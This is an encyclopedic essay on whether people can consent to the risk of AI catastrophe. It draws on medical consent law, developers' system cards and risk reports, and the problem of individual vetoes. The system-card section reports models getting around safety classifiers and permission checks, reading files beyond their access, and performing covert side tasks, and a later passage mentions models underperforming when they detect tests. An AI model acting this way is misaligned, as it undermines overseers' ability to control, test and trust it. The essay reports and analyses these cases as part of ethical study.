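# Consent to catastrophic technological risk by those who would bear it

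## What consent does and why AI catastrophe raises the question

Consent to catastrophic technological risk is a problem in applied ethics and political philosophy. A catastrophic risk here is a chance of an outcome that kills a large share of humanity, ends it, or permanently removes its control over its future. Some technologies pose such a risk, and the question is whether the people who would suffer can give the builders permission to run it, and whether the builders wrong them by going ahead without permission. Medicine has required consent for decades, and writers on risk policy have tried since at least the 1980s to extend the requirement to whole populations. The problem has become pressing again because some researchers at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, say the technology might end human life.

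The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the decision to release an AI model with a taxi driver's decision to jump a lifting bridge. A passenger is riding with her two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks her whether to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. In August 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was deciding whether to release GPT-5. His aim was also benign, to provide a useful product to many millions of customers, but on Häggström's account he too had to weigh it against some chance of killing everyone concerned.

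Häggström notes three differences between the cases. Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. The stakes are far larger, since GPT-5 might do much more good than saving five minutes, and it puts eight billion people at risk rather than four. And the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of those eight billion. Häggström thinks all these differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver, but the size of the benefit may not. A driver rushing a dying passenger to hospital would have a better case for the jump, and developers who expect AI to cure diseases can see themselves as that driver, though even he could ask the others in the car.

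### How a yes changes what others may do

A surgeon who cuts open a patient is treating them if they agreed to it and committing battery if they did not. The Ethics Centre, an Australian ethics organisation, gives similar examples: taking someone's money is theft or a gift, and entering someone's home is trespass or hospitality, depending on whether the other person said yes. Consent in this sense is a power people have over what others may do to them.

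Philosophers explain the power of consent through rights. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo describes a traveller who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a car. The owner has a right that the traveller not take the car, so the traveller owes the owner a duty not to take it. By saying yes, the owner waives that right and removes the duty. Taking the car may still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family badly needs the car that week. So consent settles whether the traveller wrongs the owner, but not whether the traveller acts rightly overall.

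A person's consent also doesn't change what is owed to others. A daring passenger in Häggström's taxi can release the driver from what he owes her, but not from what he owes the adult beside her. Likewise, if a million enthusiasts accept the risks of advanced AI, their agreement doesn't affect the claims of people who have not agreed.

Not every yes has this effect. Valid consent is agreement by a competent person who is informed, understands, and is free to refuse, so that an act which would wrong them no longer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses each of these conditions for medicine, and the taxi shows what they come to:

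- Competence: a four-year-old on the back seat cannot agree to the jump, however eagerly she shouts for it.
- Information: the driver must mention the 1%.
- Understanding: the passengers must grasp what he has told them. Volunteers in drug trials often hear a full explanation and still overrate what the trial will do for them.
- Voluntariness: a yes does not count if the driver has threatened to put the family out on a motorway at night.
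- An act of agreement: the passenger has to express her consent somehow, though a nod may be enough.

Medical practitioners apply these conditions more strictly to some interventions than to others. A nurse, for example, need not explain the remote risks of a needle prick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for a demanding form of consent grows with the risk, impact and controversy of an intervention, and with the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. A commercial project that might kill everyone would therefore call for a very demanding form of consent, if this reasoning applies outside medicine, which philosophers dispute. Uncertainty about the odds does not necessarily invalidate consent. A volunteer can validly agree to take a new drug with unknown side effects, provided they are unknown because the science is at an early stage and not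 because someone concealed them.

### The forms of consent

People often mean quite different things when they say that a population has consented, or could consent, to a risk. The table lists the forms of consent that matter for catastrophic risk.

| Form | Who agrees, and how | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Express consent | The person who bears the risk, in words or in writing | A patient signs the form for a knee operation |
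| Tacit consent | The person who bears the risk, through conduct or silence | A patient sees the needle and holds out her arm |
| Hypothetical consent | Nobody has agreed, but the person would under specified conditions | A passer-by holds back a walker who does not know that the bridge ahead is unsafe |
| Proxy consent | One person, on behalf of another who cannot consent | A parent agrees to a child's operation |
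| Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) | An Indigenous people, by its own procedures | A community's assembly decides whether a mine may open on its land |
| Collective authorisation | A majority or a representative body, with the aim of binding those who disagree | Flat owners vote for a new roof, and the outvoted pay their share |

Express and tacit consent are both actual consent, because in each case the person has done something that counts as agreeing. Tacit consent relies on a shared convention about what the conduct means. In a clinic, for example, everyone knows that holding out an arm signals agreement. Critics of tacit consent say that where no such convention exists, reading agreement into silence is a fraud.

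Hypothetical consent is stranger. John Stuart Mill used the example of the unsafe bridge in *On Liberty* (1859). The philosopher David Enoch discusses a harder version than the table suggests, in which the walker refuses to let anyone stop him. Holding him back still seems as if it might be permissible, because he would have agreed to it had he known the state of the bridge. Yet Enoch also finds it perplexing that consent nobody gave could make any moral difference. Hospitals use similar reasoning when they treat an unconscious stranger on the ground that most people would want treatment.

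In proxy consent, free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) and collective authorisation, someone actually agrees, but it need not be the person at risk. An outvoted flat owner, for example, has said no and must pay anyway. The substantive question is whether these procedures do for her what her own agreement would have done, and the answer depends on what purpose she wanted consent to serve. Whether to call them consent is partly a question of wording.

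### Two jobs for consent

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong distinguishes two reasons for wanting consent to a project that affects everybody, in his case deliberate alteration of the climate. The first is that imposing a significant risk on someone without her consent is wrong on the face of it, so whoever imposes the risk owes her a justification, which her consent would supply. The second is that consent could help make the decision legitimate. Liberal political theory has long held that institutions and their decisions are legitimate only if they can be justified to the people under them, and has treated those people's consent as a way to provide that justification.

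A case can satisfy one of these demands and fail the other. Suppose an elected council, after a fair hearing, votes to build a chemical plant beside a row of houses. The decision may be legitimate, but the families in the houses may still ask what entitles their neighbours to put them in danger. Wong notes that people who run a generally legitimate project still owe a moral justification to the individuals on whom they impose the risk. Conversely, every family might sign a release with the plant's owner, and the town could still object that a private contract had settled a public matter. Wong concentrates on legitimacy and largely sets aside what is owed to individuals.

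Häggström's essay moves within a page from individual consent to democratic consent. It begins with the thought that it would be immoral for Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent. Häggström then concedes that informed consent is poorly suited to large engineering projects, because giving everyone a right of refusal would amount to banning them. He ends by asking for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. That would answer the complaint about legitimacy, but an outvoted citizen who started, as Häggström did, from the need for her own permission would need a further argument.

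### The argument from lack of consent

Some people now publicly object that nobody asked them whether to accept the risk of AI catastrophe. In February 2026 Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for the South African Daily Maverick, quoted the technology critic and former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris, who had said on a podcast that six people were deciding the future of eight billion "without their consent". Harris said the heads of the top laboratories put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20% and are willing to take that risk, and he asked, "Did they ask us?" The 20% figure deserves some caution because it is Harris's report of what unnamed people believe, but his question would still matter if the figure were lower. Harris had raised the same theme in The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). Sidley wanted a vote but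 admitted that he had no idea what to put on the ballot. A campaign website, *Do not accept*, has since made the complaint through a parody of online terms and conditions, in which each clause begins "You accept that" and is followed by "You don't have to accept this".

Behind the slogans lies an argument with four premises:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk of death on a person needs that person's valid consent or another sufficient justification.
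2. Frontier AI developers impose such a risk on everyone.
3. Not everyone has consented.
4. Frontier AI developers have no other sufficient justification.

If all four are true, the developers wrong the people who have not consented, even if no disaster follows. Similarly, passengers can resent a driver for jumping the bridge against their wishes, even if the car lands safely.

Some critics attack premise 1 with examples from ordinary life. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that people who drive to work may run somebody over and that people who stop for a chat may pass on the flu, yet nobody collects consent for either. Governments also change traffic rules in ways that alter the number of road deaths, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly anyone thinks each citizen must agree first. These examples refute the claim that every risk needs consent,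 but premise 1 covers only serious risks. Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter, and would not object to a manoeuvre with a fatal probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is less than the danger of crossing a street. Premise 1 also allows for justifications other than consent. Traffic rules plausibly have one, since an accountable legislature makes them and nearly everyone gains from the roads. With that allowance, premise 1 is hard to deny, and the argument depends mainly on premise 4.

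Premise 2, the claim about danger, draws the loudest dissent. Häggström argues that machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world are possible, because evolution did not bring human intelligence anywhere near its ceiling and thinking does not require a biological brain. He thinks developers may build such machines fairly soon, though he considers this much more open to debate. Unless someone makes sure that the machines' goals fit human welfare, he argues, they may pursue other goals at human expense. People inside the industry have voiced the same fear. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and that Evan Hubinger, who still works there, puts the chance of human extinction above 10% within a decade. The journalist Karl Bode (2026),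 in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, considers all this misdirection that draws attention from what he sees as a much deadlier problem, the collapse of the regulators who should protect the public.

Some people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe still object to the lack of public consent. Karen Hao, a journalist who covers the industry, told Baggs and Goodall in *The chilling truth about the AI industry* that AI companies use myths of heaven and hell to justify what they do. She also objects that billions of people can neither elect the companies' leaders nor remove them. Her objection is about legitimacy, so it would hold even if there were no risk of extinction. The four-premise argument depends on a serious risk of death, because without one premise 2 is false and the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

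Taken literally, premise 3 is the safest of the four, since one unwilling adult or one newborn is enough to make it true. Those who reject it have to find consent in something other than explicit agreement. Wong describes a tradition in risk policy that infers consent from behaviour. On this view, people have in effect agreed to a new risk if they already live with a technology of comparable danger, or if their market choices reveal that they would take that much risk for the reward. Wong doubts that anyone can measure the dangers of different technologies on one scale, or that the values people act on as shoppers also govern their choices outside the market. The method would be even harder to apply to an AI catastrophe, because it is difficult to name a product with comparable stakes that people have already accepted.

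That leaves premise 4. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, as Häggström reports, thinks that the hoped-for benefits can justify the risk up to a point. Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction probability that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. He gives his own as 2%, because AI might save humanity from other threats to its existence. Häggström, who puts the present risk in double-digit percentages, warns against applying such a number to one release at a time. If each new model carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the probability of surviving them all would fall below one half at the thirty-fifth. The comparison with Faust also raises a difficulty about consent, because Faust staked only his own soul. A person who would accept a 2% chance of death in return for what AI may bring can accept that risk only for himself, and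 his neighbour may have a different limit.

Other defenders of development argue that it is inevitable. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, holds that AI will become dominant whatever anyone does, and Häggström suspects that many developers similarly believe someone else will build it if they hold back. The taxi comparison fits poorly here, because everyone on Earth is a passenger in every car at once, and one driver's caution helps them only if the other drivers are cautious too. Häggström replies that this reasoning explains the race but doesn't excuse it. He compares it to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Some developers make the stronger claim that humanity is safer if they get there before their rivals, which cannot be true of all of them. According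 to Häggström, this belief helped motivate the founding of most of the leading companies, with OpenAI growing partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI later growing partly out of distrust of OpenAI.

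## Whether AI developers' disclosures inform the people at risk

Nobody can validly accept a risk without knowing about it, so any claim that people consent to the risks of frontier AI depends on what developers tell them. Developers release most major models with a system card, which reports the model's capabilities, tests and risks. A recent one from Anthropic runs to more than 200 pages. Courts and ethics committees have spent half a century working out how much a patient or research volunteer needs to know, and their standards can be used to judge system cards.

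### How much a doctor must tell

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three legal standards of disclosure. Under the professional standard, doctors must tell patients what others in their field usually tell patients. The reasonable person standard requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent. The individual standard requires them to disclose what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own values, even if those values are unusual.

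*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) shows why judges moved away from using professional custom to decide what doctors must disclose. In 1959 the surgeon William Spence operated on Jerry Canterbury's back without telling him about a risk of paralysis, which Spence put at about 1%. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and lost the use of his legs. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk might deter them from surgery they needed. A federal appeals court in Washington held that a doctor must disclose what the patient needs to know to make a decision, regardless of what other surgeons disclose. Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it.

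The British case, *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), concerned Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who faced a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk because serious injury to the baby was unlikely and because, in the obstetrician's view, women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders stuck, and Montgomery's son suffered severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court adopted the reasonable person test and added a duty to disclose whatever the doctor should realise this patient would care about. The judges also warned that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical information she cannot be expected to grasp.

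For AI, a professional standard would require developers to disclose only what they already choose to publish, which varies between developers. *GPT 5.5*, by the AI blogger thezvi, calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. The reasonable person standard requires much more. If a 1% chance of paralysis was material in *Canterbury*, a 1% chance of death for oneself and one's children surely is too. No developer could apply the individual standard to eight billion strangers. But developers know that some people object to any appreciable risk of extinction, so they know that those people want to be told about that risk.

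### A system card read as a consent form

The US rules for federally supported research on people (45 CFR 46.116) turn these standards into a list of what a consent form must contain. The form must open with a concise account of the key information, and it may not include terms that waive volunteers' legal rights.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good test of whether disclosures inform the people at risk. Both names refer to the same model, which is open to the public as Fable, with extra safeguards, and available to vetted users as Mythos, with fewer. Anthropic did not write the card as a consent form, so gaps in it don't prove bad faith, but they show what a conscientious outsider would still have to find out elsewhere.

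| What a US consent form must give | What the card gives |
|---|---|
| Purpose and procedures | What the model is for, and how Anthropic trained and tested it |
| Reasonably foreseeable risks | Ratings for weapons, misalignment and automated research, with no percentages in the summary of findings |
| Benefits to the volunteer or others | About forty pages of results on coding, science, healthcare and other work |
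| Alternatives to taking part | No section in the contents list |
| Confidentiality of records | A note on the web crawler that gathers training data, and on how website owners can signal their preferences |
| Compensation and treatment for injury | No section in the contents list; the introduction names the Irish company that provides the models in the European Economic Area |
| Whom to contact about the research, one's rights or an injury | One line directing readers to Anthropic's Support page |
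| A statement that taking part is voluntary and that anyone may leave | No section in the contents list |

The missing items mostly presuppose that the reader has a choice. A customer can use another product, but the alternative that matters to a bystander is for Anthropic to release the model later or not at all. Compensation is a partial exception. It would be pointless after human extinction, but survivors of a smaller catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with a model's help, would have claims and would need to know whom to sue and whether that company could pay.

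The card is most informative about risks. Anthropic says the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and judges that safeguards keep the resulting catastrophic risk low "but still not negligible". It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, as "low rather than very low".

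Anthropic also discloses details that a sales department would probably have left out, all of which a reasonable person would consider material. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks switched off. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have had access to. It is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which the company considers weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

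The rating itself is harder to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August, sets out the reasoning behind it in eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour without anyone's knowledge is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment existed, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers put very different numbers on such words. If one reader takes "very unlikely" as 2% and "somewhat likely" as 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the mitigations fail is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If another reader takes the phrases as 0.1% and 80%, the chance is 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.02%. These figures are illustrations, not Anthropic's, but the first result is forty times the second and close to the risk that Spence kept from his patient.

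### "Low" and "more than 10%"

Some of Anthropic's staff give a much more alarming picture. Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, believes the company is trying its best but says it does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to TechCentral.ie. Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction, or something similarly bad, could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Anthropic responded that its models have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. People who read in the company's disclosures that the risk is "low" would want to know why one of its researchers puts it above 10%.

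The two statements concern different things. Anthropic rates its own current models with current safeguards in place, while Hubinger is talking about everything that every developer may build over ten years, including machines far more capable than today's. Hubinger has taken part in both kinds of assessment. He was one of two internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. The report concluded that the risk of their taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

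The two figures can differ widely without conflict because, as Häggström points out, risks accumulate from one release to the next. Suppose developers release 100 frontier models in the next decade, each with the same independent chance *r* of causing extinction. The total risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰, which reaches 10% when *r* is about 0.1%. Developers could then honestly report a risk of one in a thousand on each model's card, even though the 100 models together carried the risk that worries Hubinger. The danger is probably not spread evenly, and if most of it lies in later, more capable systems, a current model's share is even smaller.

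The larger quantity matters more for consent. A patient starting a course of a hundred injections needs to know the risk of the whole course, and a leaflet that gives only the risk of today's injection will mislead her even if the number is right. Anthropic could fairly reply that it can test only its own models and that Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, not a measurement. But a developer can still report what its staff believe and why, show how much their opinions differ, and label those beliefs as judgements. Doctors do something similar when they tell a patient that the evidence is limited and then say what they expect.

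Jacob Coxon made a more serious charge when he resigned from Anthropic. He said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their public language to sound sensible, and that he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, part of the public's ignorance comes from concealment, which can invalidate consent. This is one former employee's account of private conversations, and outsiders cannot check it. Marks's remark about senior staff lends it some support, but also made this particular fear public.

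### Late news and changed terms

US rules require researchers, where appropriate, to promise trial volunteers that they will share any significant new findings that might affect the volunteers' willingness to continue. Information about AI risk also changes quickly, and developers have sometimes been slow to pass it on.

The clearest case is a failure in Anthropic's protection against biological weapons. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the filters that block help with such weapons did not work on the company's platforms for collecting human feedback between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 vetted contractors held 133 million conversations there. A software setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the monitoring systems recorded nothing. Anthropic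 issued a risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off, without considering these platforms as a source of risk. It found the fault in April and disclosed it on 14 August.

After the discovery, Anthropic used another of its models to search the conversations. The search flagged 1,197 suspicious transcripts, 757 of them from the company's own teams, and found no clear malicious use. Anthropic conceded that the episode made other unknown problems more likely. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the result retroactively worsened the company's assessment for known chemical and biological weapons.

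Four months is perhaps not long for an investigation of that size. A company also has good reason to close a hole before disclosing it, but Anthropic closed this one in April and went on releasing models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still cited a "very low" alignment risk for the company's most capable public model. Three weeks later Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment to "low" because incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, rather than the hole, had increased its uncertainty. Anyone who assessed Anthropic's risks in July therefore had an out-of-date rating and did not know about the hole.

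For the August report, Anthropic also took the unusual step of giving its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asking it to judge how honest the report was. The model found the report mostly frank, but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record justified and objected that the most informative incident was missing. A model's opinion of its maker's report is weak evidence by itself, but Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it, so readers at least know that the report is incomplete.

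A developer can also change the terms on which it operates. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for handling catastrophic risks, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

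Anthropic's reason for changing its pledge is that a pause by one careful company may only let a less careful one take the lead. But anyone who tolerated its work in 2025 because of the pledge accepted different terms from those now in force. A medical researcher who removed a stopping rule halfway through a trial would need an ethics committee's approval and would normally ask the volunteers to consent again.

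Smaller revisions can be harder to spot. In August Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from models that significantly help attackers to models that can functionally replace scarce human experts. A September statement that a model does not cross the threshold therefore means something different from the same statement in the spring, and a reader who compares the two cards without the definitions will miss the change.

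### What the law requires, and for whom

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The report must also give ordinary people a way to contact the company, though a link to a support page may well satisfy this requirement. Developers must notify the state's emergency office of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could include a rating such as "low".

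Most of the information that the EU AI Act requires developers to disclose does not go to the people at risk. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and inform the companies that build products on their models. Those with the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. For the public, developers must publish a summary of the training data. New York's RAISE Act will require safety incidents to be reported to the state within 72 hours, starting in January 2027.

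None of these laws obliges a developer to inform the people at risk individually, let alone ask their permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that even in medicine, patients need not be told about every risk, so long as they can readily get the information if they suspect abuse. On that view, public system cards and incident reports meet much of the requirement to inform people. But a patient who suspects abuse can refuse treatment, change doctors or sue, while a bystander alarmed by a system card can do little beyond writing to the developer's support page or to a politician.

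### Whether anyone can be informed about an unpredictable system

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no disclosure could enable people to give informed consent to building a superintelligent system. They would have to understand what they were consenting to, he says, and nobody can explain or predict what such a system will do. He concludes that the experiment of building one can never be ethical.

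He supports the claim about prediction with a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a system more intelligent than she is, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as the system. That contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent, so she cannot predict all its decisions.

Even if the proof works, it establishes too little to support the argument about consent. A novice who plays a chess champion cannot foresee the champion's moves but can be fairly sure of losing. Patients agree to operations without knowing where each cut will go. They need to know which outcomes are possible and how likely each is, or that nobody can say how likely. The US consent rules allow for such ignorance by requiring the form, where appropriate, to warn volunteers of "currently unforeseeable" risks. Volunteers in first-in-human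 drug trials agree on roughly those terms. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person who understands a procedure poorly can still give valid consent, provided she knows her understanding is poor and takes that into account.

Yampolskiy goes too far in calling informed consent impossible. A developer could truthfully tell people that its work may lead to their deaths and that nobody can reliably estimate the odds. A person who understood this and agreed would know what she was agreeing to, even if she could not describe how the disaster would happen.

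The comparison with first-in-human trials has limits, though. Researchers run such trials only after laboratory and animal tests, and they start with small doses and few people. In a London trial in 2006, six men became critically ill within hours of taking the experimental antibody TGN1412. All six survived, and regulators later advised researchers to dose the first volunteers one at a time. No similar precaution would confine the harm from a superintelligent system to the people who had agreed to the risk. That is a strong reason not to run the experiment, but it doesn't show that a volunteer would be uninformed.

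An honest statement of uncertainty would also have to include the limits of the tests themselves. Häggström argues that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation a model will meet after release, and that a clever enough model may deliberately underperform when it recognises a test. If so, a developer can be sincerely mistaken about its own results. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. In the August report, it lists as a limitation that its models may detect tests more often than it believes. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's admission that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before deployment.

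### Experts, users and bystanders

Anthropic (2026) sets itself a high standard in its 2026 Public Benefit Report, writing that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". Critics give it some credit for trying. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but had not expected the company to disclose them all. Whether such candour informs people depends heavily on who they are.

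Experts come closest to being informed. Someone who studies AI safety professionally can follow the cards, compare successive ratings and notice a changed threshold. She still has to take much on trust, because the public version of the August report has redactions. Outside reviewers did not have full access either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assesses that section of the report. The reviewers call their assessment relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR expects different terms for future work. On the whole, experts know enough about current models to make an informed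 decision about them. They know much less about the risk of the whole enterprise, partly because nobody knows it.

Users can inform themselves about the risk, but few are likely to do so. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the launch page for a model released on 22 September, states at the top that the model had the best scores to date on the company's automated alignment tests, and refers users to the system card for details. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives the rating for catastrophic misalignment. A user who clicks through can find it within minutes, but it appears among abbreviations such as "CB-1" and "RSP" that mean nothing to most people.

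Some philosophers hold that a fair opportunity to understand makes consent valid even if the person neglects it. Others require actual understanding, which very long consent forms are known to make harder. Even on the more lenient view, the opportunity should be fair to an ordinary reader, and the judges in *Montgomery* would hardly have accepted a 200-page technical document as a substitute for talking with a patient. A short opening page in plain language would help. It could describe the worst outcomes, give the range of staff estimates and state what the tests cannot show. Technically minded users who read the cards may be adequately informed about the model they use, but most other users are not.

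Bystanders are in the worst position, because no developer approaches them. They include people who don't read English, people without internet access and people who have never heard of Anthropic. Those who do hear of the risk probably hear of it from the news. The Tribune's *AI eye-opener*, an editorial in an Indian newspaper, reported Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's admission that alignment is unsolved, but not his estimate or any developer's risk rating. A person who read it would know that insiders were frightened, but not how likely they thought a disaster was. Most of the people whose lives are at stake are therefore not informed even on the lenient view of consent, which requires that somebody put the decision to the person and offer her the facts.

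## Risks nobody can opt out of and the individual veto

Suppose a developer gave every bystander an honest account of the risk, in their own language, and asked for consent. If one person understood the account and refused, the developer could not exempt that person, because the risk is global. It would have to either ignore the refusal or abandon the project for everyone.

### A refusal that has an effect

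Individual refusal works in a hospital because doctors treat patients one at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the right to refuse lets one person without medical training overrule any number of expert physicians. But a woman who declines an operation stops only her own, so other patients can still have theirs.

People can avoid the risks of many technologies if they accept some expense or inconvenience. Those who fear flying can take the train, and a family beside a chemical plant can move. Someone who distrusts chatbots can avoid their bad advice by not using them, but she cannot avoid the risk of an AI catastrophe that way. A system that killed most of humanity would probably kill her too, even if she had never used it. Economists call street lighting non-excludable because nobody can light a street for only some passers-by. A global risk is a non-excludable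 harm, so sparing one person from it means stopping the activity for everyone.

The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with personal data. A man who uploads his DNA to a genealogy website also reveals a good deal about his sister. In *When One Affects Many*, Downes reports Anouk Ruhaak's view that "consent is meaningless without the ability to opt out". She proposes that a trustee with a legal duty to protect people's interests manage their data rights.

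Ruhaak's claim is slightly too strong. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a locked room and wakes beside a friend he has longed to see. He stays willingly, although he could not leave. An AI enthusiast is in a similar position, and his consent may well release developers from what they owe him, even though refusing would have changed nothing. But a man who disliked the company would stay only because the door was locked, so his staying would not be evidence that he had agreed to it.

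### Eight billion vetoes

Giving everyone's refusal an effect would mean giving each person an individual veto, the power to block an act by refusing consent. If each of 8 billion people decided independently and had a one-in-a-million probability of refusing, the expected number of refusals would be 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001, or 8,000. The chance that nobody refused would be (1 − 0.000001)^8,000,000,000, or about e⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, a decimal with 3,474 zeros after the point before any other digit. For an even chance that everyone consented, each person's probability of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

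People influence one another, so their answers are not independent. If one campaign or religious leader could sway everyone at once, unanimity would be more likely than the formula implies. But the expected number of refusals would still be 8,000 as long as the average probability of refusal stayed at one in a million. That probability is far too low, given how many people already object publicly, and a single firm refusal is enough to block the project.

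Vetoes become unworkable even in much smaller groups. If each person has a 1% chance of refusing, ten people will all consent about 90% of the time, but a village of 500 will do so less than 1% of the time. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, warned that a rule of actual consent would create "a society of stalemates". You could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* adds that a few residents could keep out industries that everyone else needs.

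### Hansson's objections to exporting informed consent

Since the 1980s, several writers have tried to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering, land-use planning and business. In 2006 Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, raised three objections to applying it to groups.

One objection to requiring each person's consent is that nobody can identify the affected people precisely enough to ask them. A company that plans a factory cannot say exactly whose lungs the smoke will reach. This objection is weaker when the risk is global, because the affected people include everyone alive. A developer still could not ask all of them, and some, such as infants and people not yet born, could not answer.

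Hansson also considers it unrealistic to give a veto to everyone an engineering project affects. The arithmetic above supports this view, at least for large groups.

The objection he considers most important is that, under informed consent, the public can only accept or reject a finished proposal and has no part in working out the alternatives. In a vote on whether to release GPT-5, for example, someone who wanted a slower schedule or a model only for medical research could not express that preference.

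In *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) argues for a wider public debate about technology because people often dispute the purpose of a new technology, whereas patients and doctors mostly agree that health is worth pursuing. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, complained that the masts served "addicted consumers" who wanted games. But she would give each individual less decisive authority than a patient has. A doctor can estimate the risk and leave the patient to judge whether it is worth taking, while estimates of a new technology's risk depend on disputed assumptions. She therefore accepts that lay opinion should inform the decision without binding anyone.

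Expert disagreement seems a weak reason to reduce the public's authority, since it also undermines the experts' authority. Asveld largely takes existing practices as given and concedes that respect for autonomy might require changing them.

Hansson's last two objections are that informed consent gives individuals too much power, because each of them has a veto, and too little, because they can only respond to ready-made proposals. A society could answer the second objection by letting people help design the alternatives while keeping their right to refuse, so the veto is the main obstacle. Hansson accepts that informed consent may work for a company's dealings with individual customers and employees. A developer could therefore ask a user to accept risks to her own data, but she could not consent on her neighbours' behalf.

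### The paralysis problem

Decker's observation that people drive to work without the consent of anyone they might run over illustrates what philosophers call the paralysis problem. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines the objection that a right against risk would rule out all ordinary activities. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man making toast, with perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance that his toaster will start a fire and kill his neighbour. She surely has no right to forbid him to make it.

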